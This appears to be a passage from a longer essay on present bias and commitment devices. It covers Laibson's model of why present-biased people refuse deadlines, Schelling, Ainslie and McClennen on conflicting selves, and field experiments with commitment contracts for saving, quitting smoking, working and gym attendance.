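Economists keep β separate from δ because a constant discount rate can't account for noticeable short-term impatience without implying extreme long-term impatience. Suppose someone cares 1 percent less about tomorrow than about today, and discounts each further day at the same rate. They would then care only 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6 percent, as much about a day one year from now as about today. As O'Donoghue and Rabin say, nobody cares forty times more about now than about a year from now. With β, most of the drop happens once,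 between now and later.

The person's behavior also depends on a third number, the β she believes she will have in the future. A sophisticated agent predicts this value correctly. A naive agent believes her future β will be 1, so she expects to carry out whatever she now plans. A partly naive agent expects a value between her true β and 1. For example, she might have a β of 0.7 and expect it to be 0.85.

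Laibson (2018) illustrates the difference with an example in lecture slides. A person chooses how much effort e to put into a job. The effort lowers her utility by ½e² when she makes it and raises it by e later. Looking ahead, she wants to maximize e − ½e², which gives an effort of 1. When it is time to work, she multiplies the later benefit by β, maximizes βe − ½e², and makes an effort of only β. A sophisticated agent knows this and would like to commit herself to an effort of 1. A naive agent expects to make that effort anyway, so, all else equal, she prefers not to commit.

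The example also shows that the loss from inconsistency can be small. With a β of 0.7, the person works 30 percent less than she planned, but her net benefit falls only 9 percent, from 0.5 to 0.455, because the last units of effort were barely worth making. If she expects her β to be 0.85, she thinks she will lose only about 2 percent. Underestimating her bias by half therefore reduces the apparent value of a commitment by three quarters.

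Naivety can do much more damage than this, because a naive person may predict hundreds of times that she will start a diet or write an overdue report tomorrow. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that neither a standard discounter nor a sophisticated present-biased one would keep making that mistake, yet people seem to make it often. They also warn against assuming that everything that looks like commitment shows self-knowledge. Someone who buys snacks in small packets might be protecting herself from overeating at home, or she might wrongly predict each time that she won't want more.

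### When a deadline is worse than procrastination

In the effort example, a sophisticated agent has no reason to refuse a free commitment, since nothing can change between the promise and the work. Strotz's point about uncertainty suggests that real commitments are less attractive. The economist David Laibson, whose dissertation did much to bring present bias into economics, worked out how much less attractive they are.

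Laibson's *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* starts from the observation that people rarely bind themselves in this way. In experiments, researchers can usually persuade only a minority of participants to do it, and few will pay much for it. Almost no commitment contracts have appeared on the market without the help of behavioural economists or their students.

Laibson considers a person who has to do a one-hour task and decides each day whether to do it. The hour costs her the value of whatever else she could be doing. Each day this cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $40, and she learns it before she decides. Each day of delay costs her another $5. Laibson chose this figure to fit a household that earns about $61,000 a year and loses its employer's contributions by failing to join a retirement plan. He sets δ at 1 and β at 0.7, a typical estimate.

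Laibson reports which arrangement the person chooses. Working out her expected cost in dollars shows why she chooses it. Suppose she acts on the first day when the hour costs no more than some cutoff c. On any given day, the chance of this is c/40. When she does act, the hour costs her c/2 on average, and before that she waits an average of 40/c − 1 days. Her expected total cost is therefore

V = c/2 + 5(40/c − 1).

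A lower cutoff makes the hour cheaper on average but the delay longer. Her expected total cost is lowest where its derivative, ½ − 200/c², equals zero, which is at a cutoff of $20. She then acts on half of all days, spends an average of $10 on the hour, and waits one day on average at a cost of $5, for a total of $15. This is the ideal rule. As a check, she should be indifferent when the hour costs exactly $20, because waiting would cost her $5 for the day plus an expected $15 afterwards.

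A self-aware procrastinator doesn't follow this rule. On the day, she compares the full cost of acting now with 0.7 times the later cost of waiting, so her cutoff is

c = 0.7(5 + V).

Putting the formula for V into this equation gives c² = 140/0.65, so the cutoff is about $14.68. She gets a cheaper hour, at $7.34 on average, but delay now costs her $8.63. The total is about $15.97, of which 97 cents is due to her present bias.

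Now suppose she can commit, free of charge, to doing the task on the first day. She would then have to do it whatever the hour cost that day, which is $20 on average. The commitment would stop her procrastinating but leave her $4.03 worse off, because she could no longer wait for a cheap day. She therefore has good reason to refuse it, even though she knows exactly how biased she is.

An agent who underestimates her bias sees even less reason to accept. The same equations give these figures, in which the partly naive agent expects a β of 0.85:

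| Agent or arrangement | Highest cost at which she acts | Total cost she expects | Average total cost in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal rule | $20.00 | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Self-aware | $14.68 | $15.97 | $15.97 |
| Partly naive | $14.16 | $15.23 | $16.20 |
| Naive | $14.00 | $15.00 | $16.29 |
| Binding deadline | any cost | $20.00 | $20.00 |

The naive agent loses the most from her bias, $1.29, but expects to lose nothing. The partly naive agent loses $1.20 but expects to lose 23 cents.

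A deadline is more useful when delay is more expensive. With the same range of hourly costs, the self-aware agent should accept a free deadline if each day of delay costs between about $11 and $37. Above $37, she would do the task at once without a deadline. For the partly naive agent, the range shrinks to about $15 to $27. A free deadline helps the self-aware agent most when delay costs about $22 a day, but even then it saves her only $1.98.

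Any realistic price for the contract therefore outweighs the benefit. Laibson roughly estimates the cost of setting one up, including the effort, at $5. He calls commitment a "hothouse flower", and at that price the agent chooses it in only two kinds of case. In the first, the cost of the hour hardly varies, so a deadline sacrifices little flexibility, and delay costs little, so the agent would otherwise keep putting the task off. Even then, a partly naive agent no longer wants the contract once it costs $3.53. In the second, delay is very expensive and the cost of the hour can be about $160 above or below its average, which means that on some days she would happily pay over $100 to do the task.

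His result makes a low demand for contracts much less surprising, but the small losses depend on his assumption that days when the task is easy come often. Even his naive agent has a 35 percent chance of doing the task on any given day, so her chance of putting it off for a whole month is only a few in a million. She doesn't much resemble people who spend years meaning to start a diet.

Suppose instead that the hour costs exactly $20 every day. The naive agent expects to do the task tomorrow, so waiting seems to cost her 0.7 × (5 + 20), or $17.50, which is less than $20, and she waits. The next day she makes the same calculation and waits again, and after a year she has lost $1,825. A free deadline would save her nearly all of that, but she sees no need for one. Almost all of her loss in this version comes from not knowing that she is inconsistent, since a self-aware agent would delay by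 a day at most, knowing that she can't rely on her later self to act.

Maxted (2023), a study of saving and credit card borrowing, finds that present bias can greatly reduce people's welfare and that financial commitment devices, such as assets they can't easily sell, do little to help. If so, people may leave a harmful fault alone because the available devices don't work well on it, which is one reason not to conclude that present bias is generally harmless. *Private Paternalism the Commitment Puzzle and Model Free Equilibrium* (2018) explores another possibility, that employers may set deadlines for people who see no need for them.

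### What a better tool would be worth

Laibson's paper is about contracts and doesn't consider self-modification, but we can estimate the value of self-modification from his numbers. The estimate is an inference from his model rather than one of his results.

Suppose the self-aware agent could change herself to follow the ideal rule. She could still wait when the hour was expensive, and her expected cost would fall from $15.97 to $15. The change would save her about $1, whereas the deadline would cost her $4. An agent who sensibly refuses the deadline should therefore accept the change, provided it costs less than it saves and does no other harm.

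A contract can't easily achieve the same result, because only she knows what the hour is worth on a given day. A friend enforcing the rule would have to take her word for it, and on a day when the hour was worth $18, she would be tempted to say $25. An agent that could rewrite its own decision rule would not need someone else to apply it.

Demand for commitment is low in this example partly because the tools are crude (the inability explanation) and partly because the stakes are small (the low-payoff explanation). Across a thousand similar tasks, though, the modification would save about $970, while contracts would require a thousand separate deadlines. An agent that wanted to be coherent might also refuse to bind itself, so refusal is weak evidence against the drive toward rationality.

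She might still put off the repair, because it would take effort now and bring benefits later, and that is the sort of task she procrastinates on. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a similar problem with retirement savings, where naive people delay arranging their investments.

The result also depends on what she modifies. If she installs the ideal rule but keeps her old way of weighing the future, she will want to remove the rule on a day when the hour costs $18. The rule requires her to act, but she values the cost of waiting at only 0.7 × (5 + 15), or $14. If she can still edit herself as easily as before, she may well remove it. If she had changed β to 1 instead, she would compare $18 with $20 and have no wish to undo anything. Being able to modify itself freely therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will be consistent, because it can also remove its own rules.

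### Selves without a referee

The dollar totals are calculated from the viewpoint of the day before the task begins, when the agent gives all later days equal weight. By that measure, the ideal rule is clearly an improvement, but the totals don't show that on the $18 day itself she thinks the rule makes her worse off.

O'Donoghue and Rabin prefer to judge such cases by long-run utility, setting β to 1, but acknowledge that economists have not agreed on a standard. The test in earlier work was whether a change was an improvement from the person's point of view at every date. The two approaches lead to different conclusions on the $18 day, though O'Donoghue and Rabin report that they often lead to the same ones.

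In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling doubts that any part of a person in conflict with herself can settle the conflict. He contrasts two hotel guests who both know they will want to watch a film tonight. One makes sure that her room has a television, while the other would pay extra to have hers disconnected. The first guest has ordinary changing moods and can plan for all of them, as a fair-minded parent plans for several children. Schelling finds no such planner in the second guest. He describes her as if she had several selves that take turns in command, each with strong views about what the others should do. He thinks these selves are playing a strategic game, with no agreed way to add up their interests.

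His main example is a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and three sailors hold him down while the blacksmith approaches with a hot iron to seal the wound. Ahab understands what will happen if the wound isn't sealed, but he still begs them to stop. They burn him anyway, and he later shows no resentment.

Schelling at first thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Then he doubted that the thanks would prove anything. A man who has recovered is no longer facing the iron, and he might take back his thanks if he learned that his other leg needed the same treatment. Schelling concluded that he could not compare the hour of agony with the years of life, and that he was simply siding with the Ahab who wants to live.

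The same doubt applies to long-run utility. Schelling remarks that he writes only when he is awake, so his writing doesn't represent the self that would rather stay in bed. Economists who set β to 1 are also usually not facing the temptation when they do so, and may leave out the tempted self's preferences in the same way.

If Schelling is right, a person who binds herself may only be letting one of her preferences prevail over another, without becoming more coherent. Schelling (1980), in *The intimate contest for self-command*, gives an example from his childhood. After seeing a film about Antarctic exploration, he decided to toughen himself by going to bed with one blanket too few. Each night he woke up cold, cursed the boy who had removed the blanket, and resolved to put it back. But at the next bedtime he was warm again and dreaming of Antarctica, and he left the blanket off. His bedtime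 preference prevailed every time because he made the decision while he was warm, and the conflict between the two preferences remained.

Schelling mentions in a footnote the philosopher Jon Elster's suggestion for identifying the authentic self, which is to side with the self that plans ahead. Typically only one of the two selves plans ahead and tries to restrict the other, while the other cares only about the present episode. Elster's test gives the right answer for most smokers, but skill at planning doesn't show that a plan is good. Schelling describes people who resolve out of vanity to starve themselves until they are as thin as film stars, and who occasionally give up and enjoy a good meal with friends. He finds it much harder to say which self deserves support in their case.

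American law usually lets a person's present self decide. According to Schelling, a person can't authorize a weight-loss camp to hold her after she asks to leave, because a promise to oneself has no legal force. This protects people from plans they have come to reject, but it also removes some of the strongest tools for keeping a plan.

Schelling also doubted that a change in discount rate could explain all these conflicts. A person who furiously scratches an itching rash, knowing that it will soon itch more, would have to discount the future by about 100 percent a minute. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don’t Let Me Do That!*, review models with more than one discount rate. In their account, precommitment arises in a brain with several decision-making systems that discount at different rates. If this is how people work, there may be no single β to repair, and a person who wanted to change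 herself would first have to decide which system's rate to adopt.

### Keeping a plan without ropes

People sometimes keep to a plan without a contract, a deadline or other people to hold them to it. George Ainslie explains this as bargaining between a person's present and future selves. Like Schelling, he rejects the idea of a higher faculty that stands above the conflict, but he thinks the selves can often reach a truce.

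His theory relies on a hyperbolic discount curve, which is steep at first and then flattens. A reward of size A after a delay of D days has a present value of A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. If k is 1 and a person can have either a treat worth 11 tonight or a benefit worth 20 tomorrow, the benefit is now worth only 20/2 = 10, so she takes the treat.

But suppose she will face the same choice in each of the next two weeks, and tonight she decides for all three. The three treats are worth 11 + 11/8 + 11/15, or about 13.1. The three benefits are worth 20/2 + 20/9 + 20/16, or about 13.5, so she chooses the benefits. With a constant discount rate, combining the choices would make no difference, because the ratio between treat and benefit would be the same every week.

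In real life she can't make next week's choice tonight, but Ainslie (2017), in *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit*, argues that she can get a similar effect by treating tonight's choice as a test case. How she behaves now is her best evidence of how she will behave next time. A dieter who eats one forbidden dessert gains almost no weight from it, but she loses some confidence that she will keep to the diet, and with it some of her reason to refuse the next dessert. Ainslie compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player is tempted to cheat but all do badly if everyone cheats. The players are her successive selves, each of whom would like to indulge while the later ones abstain. Their agreements to cooperate become personal rules, such as never drinking before dinner.

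Personal rules come from inside the person, but Ainslie says that they compensate for the underlying discounting without changing it, so in the terms used here they are a form of binding. They are also brittle. Each choice counts as evidence about all the others, so one lapse can persuade a person that her will is weak in that area, and she may give up trying there.

This picture gives some support to the drive toward rationality. Each self has an incentive to be more consistent, and Ainslie observes that people learn to be fairly consistent about money because otherwise somebody would take advantage of them. Omohundro makes a very similar argument about markets. But the incentive leads to a set of workable rules rather than a single utility function, and the conflict between the selves remains.

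The philosopher Edward McClennen is more optimistic. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (1993), he grants that consistent planners avoid the traps that exploit people who keep changing their minds, but he thinks they give up too much to do so. If they hire someone to enforce a plan, they lose the fee, some freedom, and the chance to adapt if things go wrong. Ulysses, for example, risked a mutiny while he was tied up.

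McClennen blames an assumption that he calls separability. An agent who accepts it treats each choice as if she were meeting it for the first time, so an earlier plan gives her no reason to do anything. A resolute agent rejects separability and makes her later behaviour fit her plan, rather than choosing a plan to fit her predicted behaviour. In the television example, she watches one episode and stops. She can still change the plan if she learns something new, but she doesn't reconsider it merely because she has reached the next decision.

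McClennen argues that the consistent planner has a reason to change herself. Only her own disposition to reconsider keeps her from the better result, so if she sees this, she should change that disposition. Omohundro's self-improving system would reason in much the same way. McClennen sees resoluteness as cooperation between selves who all benefit, rather than the tyranny of an earlier self over a later one, and he thinks a fully rational person would rarely need commitment devices.

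McClennen distinguishes between a reading of the Ulysses story in which the song changes how Ulysses sees his options, so that his reasoning leads him astray, and one in which it overwhelms him, as a physically addictive drug might. He discusses only the first, and he accepts that the argument for resoluteness is weaker for people who doubt their own ability to choose rationally. Someone who has broken the same resolution many times has good reason for that doubt, so binding herself may be the right choice even if McClennen is correct about ideal agents.

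*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* raises a more basic objection. After the first episode, the worker prefers one episode to none, so by her current preferences resoluteness is better than leaving the television off. But she also prefers two episodes to one, so by those same preferences the best strategy would have been to watch both. If rationality means serving one's preferences, and hers change, then no strategy is best by her standards throughout. Her earlier and later selves both want to avoid the burden of commitment devices, but they still disagree about the second episode.

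The paper suggests that temporary preferences may misrepresent what a person really cares about. If the worker has a stable concern for her job and her enjoyment of the break, and one episode serves it best, then she should stop after one, and explaining why requires no special theory of resoluteness. Binding herself would then be a clumsy way of acting on a standard she already has, as one would expect if people have a drive toward rationality. If she has no stable standard, binding only determines which of her preferences she acts on.

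Regret may help tell these cases apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by the philosopher Michael Bratman that a planner should consider how she will see things once the plan is over. The worker would regret the second episode, since her original preferences return when it ends. Her judgments before and after agree, which is some evidence of a lasting concern. But Bratman allows that regret can be mistaken. Schelling's worry about Ahab also applies, because she makes both judgments when she isn't tempted.

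## Field experiments with commitment contracts

Many people sign commitment contracts when researchers offer them, although on Laibson's figures a person who knows that she is present-biased should usually turn down a binding deadline. Economists have studied these contracts mainly through field experiments, in which they offer a real contract to randomly chosen people and compare them with similar people who get no offer. Random selection matters because people who volunteer for a savings plan or a contract to stop smoking would probably do better than others anyway.

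### Savings accounts in the Philippines

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested an account that a small bank on the island of Mindanao introduced in 2003. Clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same 4 percent interest as an ordinary one and differed only in this restriction. The bank offered it to 710 clients, and 202 (28 percent) opened one.

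A year later, clients selected for the offer had increased their savings by an average of 411 pesos (about $8) more than a control group, or about 81 percent of their starting savings. That average includes people who declined the account. Half of those who opened one made no deposits after the initial 100 pesos. Of the 62 who had locked their money until they reached a certain amount, six reached it within the year. A third group received only a visit from a marketer who encouraged them to save in their existing accounts. Clients offered the locked account saved more than this group, but the difference could have been due to chance. After two and a half years, the gain over the control group had shrunk to 33 percent, which could also have been due to chance.

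The researchers tested whether people with inconsistent preferences were more likely to open the account. Before offering it, they asked clients whether they would rather have 200 pesos now or a larger sum in a month, and then whether they would make the same choice if both dates were six months later. Women who were impatient about the near choice and more patient about the distant one were about 16 percentage points more likely to open the account. The difference for men was about 5 points and could have been due to chance.

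This is some evidence that the women were protecting their savings from themselves, but they may also have wanted to keep the money from their families. According to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines*, married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on things like sewing machines and kitchen appliances when the bank offered them the account. A woman who keeps money from her husband may have consistent preferences and just disagree with him about how to spend it.

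John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, tested a stricter account at another Mindanao bank, with 913 people from low-income areas. All of them received a personal savings plan and a free ordinary account with 100 pesos in it. The bank then offered a random half of them an account that required a deposit every week or two. Clients set their own penalty for defaulting, which went to charity. The bank offered another quarter of the sample the locked account from the earlier trial and made no further offer to the remaining quarter.

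Fewer people took the instalment account than the locked one (27 percent against 42 percent), but it raised savings much more. By people's goal dates, about 130 days later on average, the offer of the instalment account had increased their bank savings by 429 pesos, and the offer of the locked account had increased them by 148. The control group had saved 27 pesos. But 55 percent of those who opened instalment accounts defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage.

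More than half of the defaults came immediately after the client opened the account, and most clients who got past that point completed their plans. John argues that bad luck would not produce this pattern, since illness and lost income should interrupt plans at every stage. She thinks many clients chose penalties that were too small to work.

This can happen to someone who knows about her present bias but underestimates it. Suppose that making a deposit means giving up 100 pesos' worth of enjoyment now for 120 pesos' worth later. With a β of 0.7, a woman values the later benefit at only 84 pesos when the deposit is due, so she skips it. A later penalty of F pesos for skipping will change her mind if 0.7 × (120 + F) is at least 100, which requires a penalty of about 23 pesos. But if she expects her β to be 0.8, she thinks 5 pesos will be enough, because 0.8 × 125 = 100. She has a reason not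 to set the penalty higher, since an emergency might force her to pay it. So she signs up with a penalty of 5 pesos, skips the deposit anyway, and ends up 5 pesos worse off than if she had not signed up.

John's data are consistent with this explanation. She measured awareness by combining people's inconsistent choices with their own reports of temptation. For a given level of inconsistency, more aware people were less likely to open the instalment account. The more aware people who did open one chose higher penalties and defaulted less.

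### Smokers who put their own money at risk

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested a similar idea on a harder problem, quitting smoking. Bank staff approached smokers on the street in Mindanao, recruited 2,000 of them, and offered 781 a contract. Smokers who signed deposited at least 50 pesos and could add more each week for six months, but could not withdraw anything. After six months, they took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, the bank returned their money without interest, and if they failed, it gave the money to charity.

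Eighty-three smokers, or 11 percent, signed the contract. They deposited an average of about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income, and 54 of them failed the test and lost their money.

Even so, the offer seems to have helped. After twelve months, the researchers tested everyone they could find. They gave at most two days' notice and no deposits were at stake, so nobody had a reason to stop smoking just for the test. Smokers who received the offer were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was roughly 9 to 15 percent. The figures depend on how one counts the people who did not take the test.

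The contract probably accounts for only part of this. At twelve months, 21 of the 83 signers (25 percent) passed, including 14 of the 29 who had passed at six months and seven who had failed then. If the contract helped only the people who signed it, even an effect of 3.4 percentage points across everyone who got the offer would mean that it made about 32 percent of signers quit, which is more than the share who passed. Some of the estimated effect must therefore come from chance, or from the offer's influence on smokers who declined it.

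Most of the smokers could have a bank employee visit them every week to collect deposits, and 12 percent of that group signed the contract, compared with 4 percent of those who had to go to the bank. Giné and colleagues could not tell how much of the contract's effect came from the money at risk and how much from the visits. They disclose that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board.

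Three years after the offer, the researchers interviewed three people who had passed the first test. Two still didn't smoke, and both thought they would have quit eventually without the contract. The third worked in a bar where customers and colleagues kept offering her cigarettes. She had resisted while she was afraid of losing her savings, but she relapsed after about a year and was smoking about 20 cigarettes a day. The contract bound her for a time without removing her desire to smoke. Its effect on the other two may have been closer to repair, since they stayed off cigarettes long after the penalty had ended.

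### Contracts for working harder and staying sober

The savings and smoking trials asked people to sign once and then wait for months. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) instead let data-entry workers in India choose repeatedly over a year whether to commit. The 102 workers earned 0.03 rupees for each field they entered accurately, according to *The Impact of Commitment Contracts on Workplace Productivity in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. Under a penalty contract, workers earned the usual rate if they met a target and half that rate if they fell short.

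With a target of 4,000 fields, for example, a worker who entered 4,000 would earn 120 rupees, and one who entered 3,999 would earn about 60. Without the contract, both would earn about 120. Meeting the target brought no bonus, so the contract could only lower a worker's pay for the same work. Workers still chose such contracts 36 percent of the time, and Kaur and colleagues estimate that using them raised output as much as an 18 percent increase in the piece rate would have.

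The researchers also varied the day on which workers received their weekly pay. Workers put in more effort as payday approached, and output rose 8 percent over the pay week, according to a summary of the research grant on Grantome, a database of funded projects. Such a rise within a few days is consistent with present bias but not with a plausible constant discount rate. Kaur and colleagues found that a worker's response to payday correlated strongly with her response to the contracts. This connects the demand for commitment to time inconsistency more convincingly than a survey question about hypothetical payments in pesos does.

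In *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) studied 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in the Indian city of Chennai for three weeks. In his survey of 1,227 low-income workers there, about 76 percent had drunk alcohol the day before, according to MIT News. Drivers could choose between an unconditional payment and one they would receive only if they were sober. A majority were willing to give up substantial sums for the incentive to stay sober.

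The incentives reduced daytime drinking but left total drinking unchanged, so the drivers presumably drank more in the evening. Schilbach found no evidence that sobriety affected how much they worked or earned, but it raised their savings by 50 percent. Restricting daytime drinking seems to have also improved their decisions about saving, although three weeks is too short to learn whether the improvement lasted.

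The trials in India had better completion rates than most. John compared the share of people who fulfilled their contracts across the published studies and often found it well below half. In Schilbach's trial, drivers who had chosen the sobriety incentive passed the alcohol test 63 percent of the time. The data-entry workers also did well, which John attributes to large stakes and cautious targets.

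### Gym members who chose opposite contracts

*Who Chooses Commitment?*, by Mariana Carrera and four other economists, reports a gym experiment that gives reason to doubt that signing a commitment contract shows a person knows about her own inconsistency. The economists asked 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest to choose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment could never be worth more than the certain one. They then gave them the opposite choice, between $80 for certain and $80 only if they visited 11 times or fewer. Most of the members also answered both questions with thresholds of 8 and 16 visits.

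| Threshold | Chose the contract to reach it | Chose the contract to stay below it | Share of those who chose the first contract who also chose the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | 34% | 47% |
| 12 visits | 49% | 31% | 43% |
| 16 visits | 32% | 27% | 43% |

Some members, such as a student with exams coming up, may have wanted to exercise less. But it makes no sense to want a penalty both for going fewer than 12 times and for going 12 times or more. People who chose one contract were more likely than other members to choose its opposite, although they should have been less likely to if they had been pursuing real goals.

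The researchers' explanation is noisy valuation. People struggle to judge what an unfamiliar contract is worth to them, so they sometimes overvalue it and sometimes undervalue it. These errors often don't cancel out in a choice between yes and no. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 want a contract and everyone has a 10 percent chance of choosing wrongly. Then 45 of the 50 will take it, and so will 95 of the other 950. Take-up will be 14 percent, and about two thirds of the people who sign will not have wanted the contract. Those who make the largest errors will tend to make them about both contracts, which explains why the same people chose opposite ones. Some members may also just like saying yes, or assume that researchers would only offer them something worthwhile.

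Only 3.5 percent of members failed an attention check, and 95 percent correctly answered two questions about percentages and division, so carelessness alone does not explain their choices. They also understood the difference between the contracts. Members who expected to make many visits thought they would do well under a contract for more visits and badly under one for fewer, even if they chose both. Not all of them were collecting easy money either, since members who expected to exceed a limit by two or more visits were nearly as likely as everyone else to accept it.

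More than half of the people who signed up for more visits turned down the opposite contract, so noise may not explain all of the demand. But people who chose only the contract for more visits did not score higher on the researchers' separate measure of how much members valued changing their own behaviour.

### How much of their own bias people expect

That separate measure depends on three quantities: how often members expected to go to the gym, how often they went, and how often they wanted to go. The first two are easy to observe. Without any incentive, members predicted 11.5 visits over four weeks but made only 7.2.

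To find out how often members wanted to go, the researchers asked members what they would pay for an incentive. Someone with no present bias should value an extra dollar per visit at about the amount she expects to earn from it. If she values it at more than that, she must also value the push to go more often. Members expected to make about 13 visits if they earned a dollar for each, but on average they valued that offer at $18.30. People may like any incentive more than none, so the researchers left this first dollar out of their main calculation. They still estimated that members would pay $1.78 to have their future selves make one more visit.

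They combined these measurements with assumptions about how the effort of going varies from day to day, and estimated an average β of 0.55 and an average believed β of 0.84. The average member therefore expected to discount the health benefits of exercise by 16 percent when the time came but discounted them by 45 percent, so she anticipated a little over a third of her bias.

Carrera and colleagues list five other studies that estimated both numbers. The last column below divides the bias people expected by the bias they had:

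| Behaviour studied | Actual β | Believed β | Share of the bias that people expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of insecticide-treated bed nets | 0.31 | 0.73 | 39% |
| Care for high blood pressure in India | 0.37 | 0.80 | 32% |
| Going to the gym | 0.55 | 0.84 | 36% |
| Giving up smoking | 0.67 | 0.85 | 45% |
| Payday borrowing | 0.74 | 0.77 | 88% |
| Unpleasant tasks in an experiment | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0% |

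The studies used different methods, so small differences between the rows mean little. Still, people underestimated their bias in every study, and only payday borrowers came close to predicting it accurately.

Before the gym members made any choices, the researchers randomly gave half of them information about their past attendance. At first this was only a graph of their visits over the previous 20 weeks, and it had no effect on their predictions. The researchers then added a question about the graph and told members that earlier participants had overestimated their attendance by about one visit a week. This fuller information made members more aware of their bias but did not reduce it. Believed β was 0.78 among members who received it and 0.86 among those who received no information, while actual β was 0.54 in both groups.

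The fuller information also made members value a change in their behaviour more but want the contracts less. The share who chose contracts for more visits fell by 8 percentage points, from about 52 percent. Both reactions are reasonable. A woman who learns that she skips the gym more often than she thought has more reason to want an incentive, but she is also more likely than she thought to miss the target and lose $80. The small payments for each visit carried no such risk.

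### Whether the contracts did any good

In the last wave of the experiment, the researchers randomly gave some members the 12-visit contract, whether or not they had asked for it. The contract raised attendance by about 3.5 visits among those who had wanted it and 4.0 among those who had not. But 35 percent of the members who had wanted the contract missed the target and lost $80 each, an average loss of $28 across that group.

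After allowing for the health benefits and the effort of the extra visits, the researchers estimated that the contracts left the members who chose them worse off by $7.91 at 8 visits, $18.69 at 12 and $10.51 at 16. But when the researchers counted the forfeited money as a benefit to somebody else, the contracts did a little good overall.

Paying every member $1.90 per visit would have been better than offering the 12-visit contract, raising average attendance as much with a net gain to society of $4.39 per person. The contract affected only the people who chose it, and they put off many visits until the end of the four weeks, when fitting them in took more effort. The subsidy would have spread the extra visits more evenly over people and days.

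These estimates rely on the long-run standard that Schelling's argument calls into question. Bryan and colleagues raise a more practical worry with the example of Rachel, a runner who promises a friend $1,000 if she walks any part of a ten-mile run. The contract can harm her even if it keeps her running, because at mile eight she knows how much running hurts, which she may have forgotten when she signed. A gym member likewise knows more on the day about how tired she is than she did when she signed. Giving more weight to her judgment on the day would make the extra visits look less valuable, so it would hardly strengthen the case for the contracts.

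### Why few companies sell commitment

By August 2021, Carrera and her colleagues had found 33 studies of how many people accept commitment contracts. The average acceptance rate was 37 percent for contracts with penalties and 45 percent for contracts that removed an option. If demand is really this high, it is odd that so few companies sell such contracts.

Part of the answer is that people risk other people's money more readily than their own. Average take-up of penalty contracts was 22 percent when participants staked their own money and 47 percent when the researchers provided it. The gym contracts were of the second kind, since members risked $80 they had not had before. Participants also didn't have to search for a contract or pay for one, and in the Philippine trials bank staff brought the offer to them.

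Noisy valuation probably inflates the figures further. *Who Chooses Commitment?* discusses a laboratory experiment by Ned Augenblick and colleagues in which 59 percent of participants accepted a restriction on their choices, but only 33 percent had shown present bias in the work they chose to do. Demand fell substantially when the restriction had a small price. A company has to charge something, so it would lose many of the people who accept a free offer without wanting it much.

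Ashraf and colleagues point out that a locked account appeals only to customers who know they have trouble with self-control, and a bank may doubt that it has enough of them to justify offering one. Although commitment contracts are rare, people often get commitment as part of something else. A mortgage forces its holder to save, and some taxpayers have too much tax withheld to get a refund later. In the early twentieth century, many Americans joined Christmas clubs, which committed them to regular deposits and limited their withdrawals. Before the trial on Mindanao began, some banks there were already lending customers locked boxes and keeping the key.

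The experiments and the market are broadly consistent. Perhaps a fifth of people will accept a free penalty contract that puts their own money at stake, some by mistake, and fewer will seek one out and pay for it.

### Whether people learn to choose better

If people sign the wrong contracts by mistake, they might improve with practice. The data-entry workers provide the best evidence that they do. At first, the workers who chose penalty contracts were not especially likely to show signs of time inconsistency, but after repeated exposure they were. Kaur and colleagues also found that the correlation between workers' responses to contracts and to paydays grew with experience.

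Other people have plenty of experience but seem to learn little from it. Gym members could have predicted their visits fairly well from their attendance the month before, but they expected to go about four times more than they did. New Year's resolutions follow a similar pattern. Bryan and colleagues cite one survey in which 52 percent of people who made resolutions were confident of success and 12 percent succeeded. In another survey they cite, roughly 60 percent of the resolutions for 2009 repeated ones that had failed in 2008.

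The data-entry workers may have learned more because they faced the same choice repeatedly and soon saw the result in their pay. Payday borrowers, who also predict their bias well, may get similarly clear feedback when a loan falls due. People who make resolutions get feedback only once a year, and they usually have some excuse for the last failure. This explanation is only a guess, since no trial has compared fast and slow feedback on the same task. If it is right, people can learn to recognize their own inconsistencies, but only one activity at a time.

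Higher stakes might also make people choose more carefully. Carrera and her colleagues suggest that this could make choices in the savings, data-entry and sobriety trials less noisy than those of their gym members, but they did not test it.

### Which explanation fits the trials

Of the four explanations for people's limited success, unawareness has the most direct support, because several studies measured it and found that people anticipated only part of their bias. People who see no problem should refuse help, but unawareness mostly showed up differently, with many of the savers and gym members accepting help that was wrong for them. Greater awareness also had only some of the effects that the explanation predicts. The gym members who learned about their bias wanted to change more, but they were as biased as before and less interested in the contracts.

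That result gives some support to the inability explanation too. These members knew more about their problem and would pay more to solve it, but the contract was a poor solution. The 54 smokers who lost their deposits also support this explanation. They wanted to quit enough to risk their own money, but the contract was too weak or nicotine was too strong. On the other hand, Philippine savers were more willing to take the locked account than the instalment account, even though the instalment account raised savings about three times as much. This is weak evidence that people reject better tools, because the savers may have sensibly feared the penalty and could not have known how well either account would work.

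Low payoff is a good explanation for low take-up at the gym, where members valued an extra visit at less than $2. It is harder to apply to smoking, which does far more damage than a missed workout. Of the smokers who were offered a contract, 73 percent wanted to quit at some point in their lives, but only 18 percent wanted to quit now. Compared with that 18 percent, the 11 percent take-up rate doesn't look very low. But present bias would also make smokers want to put off quitting, so their lack of urgency doesn't show that quitting was worth little to them.

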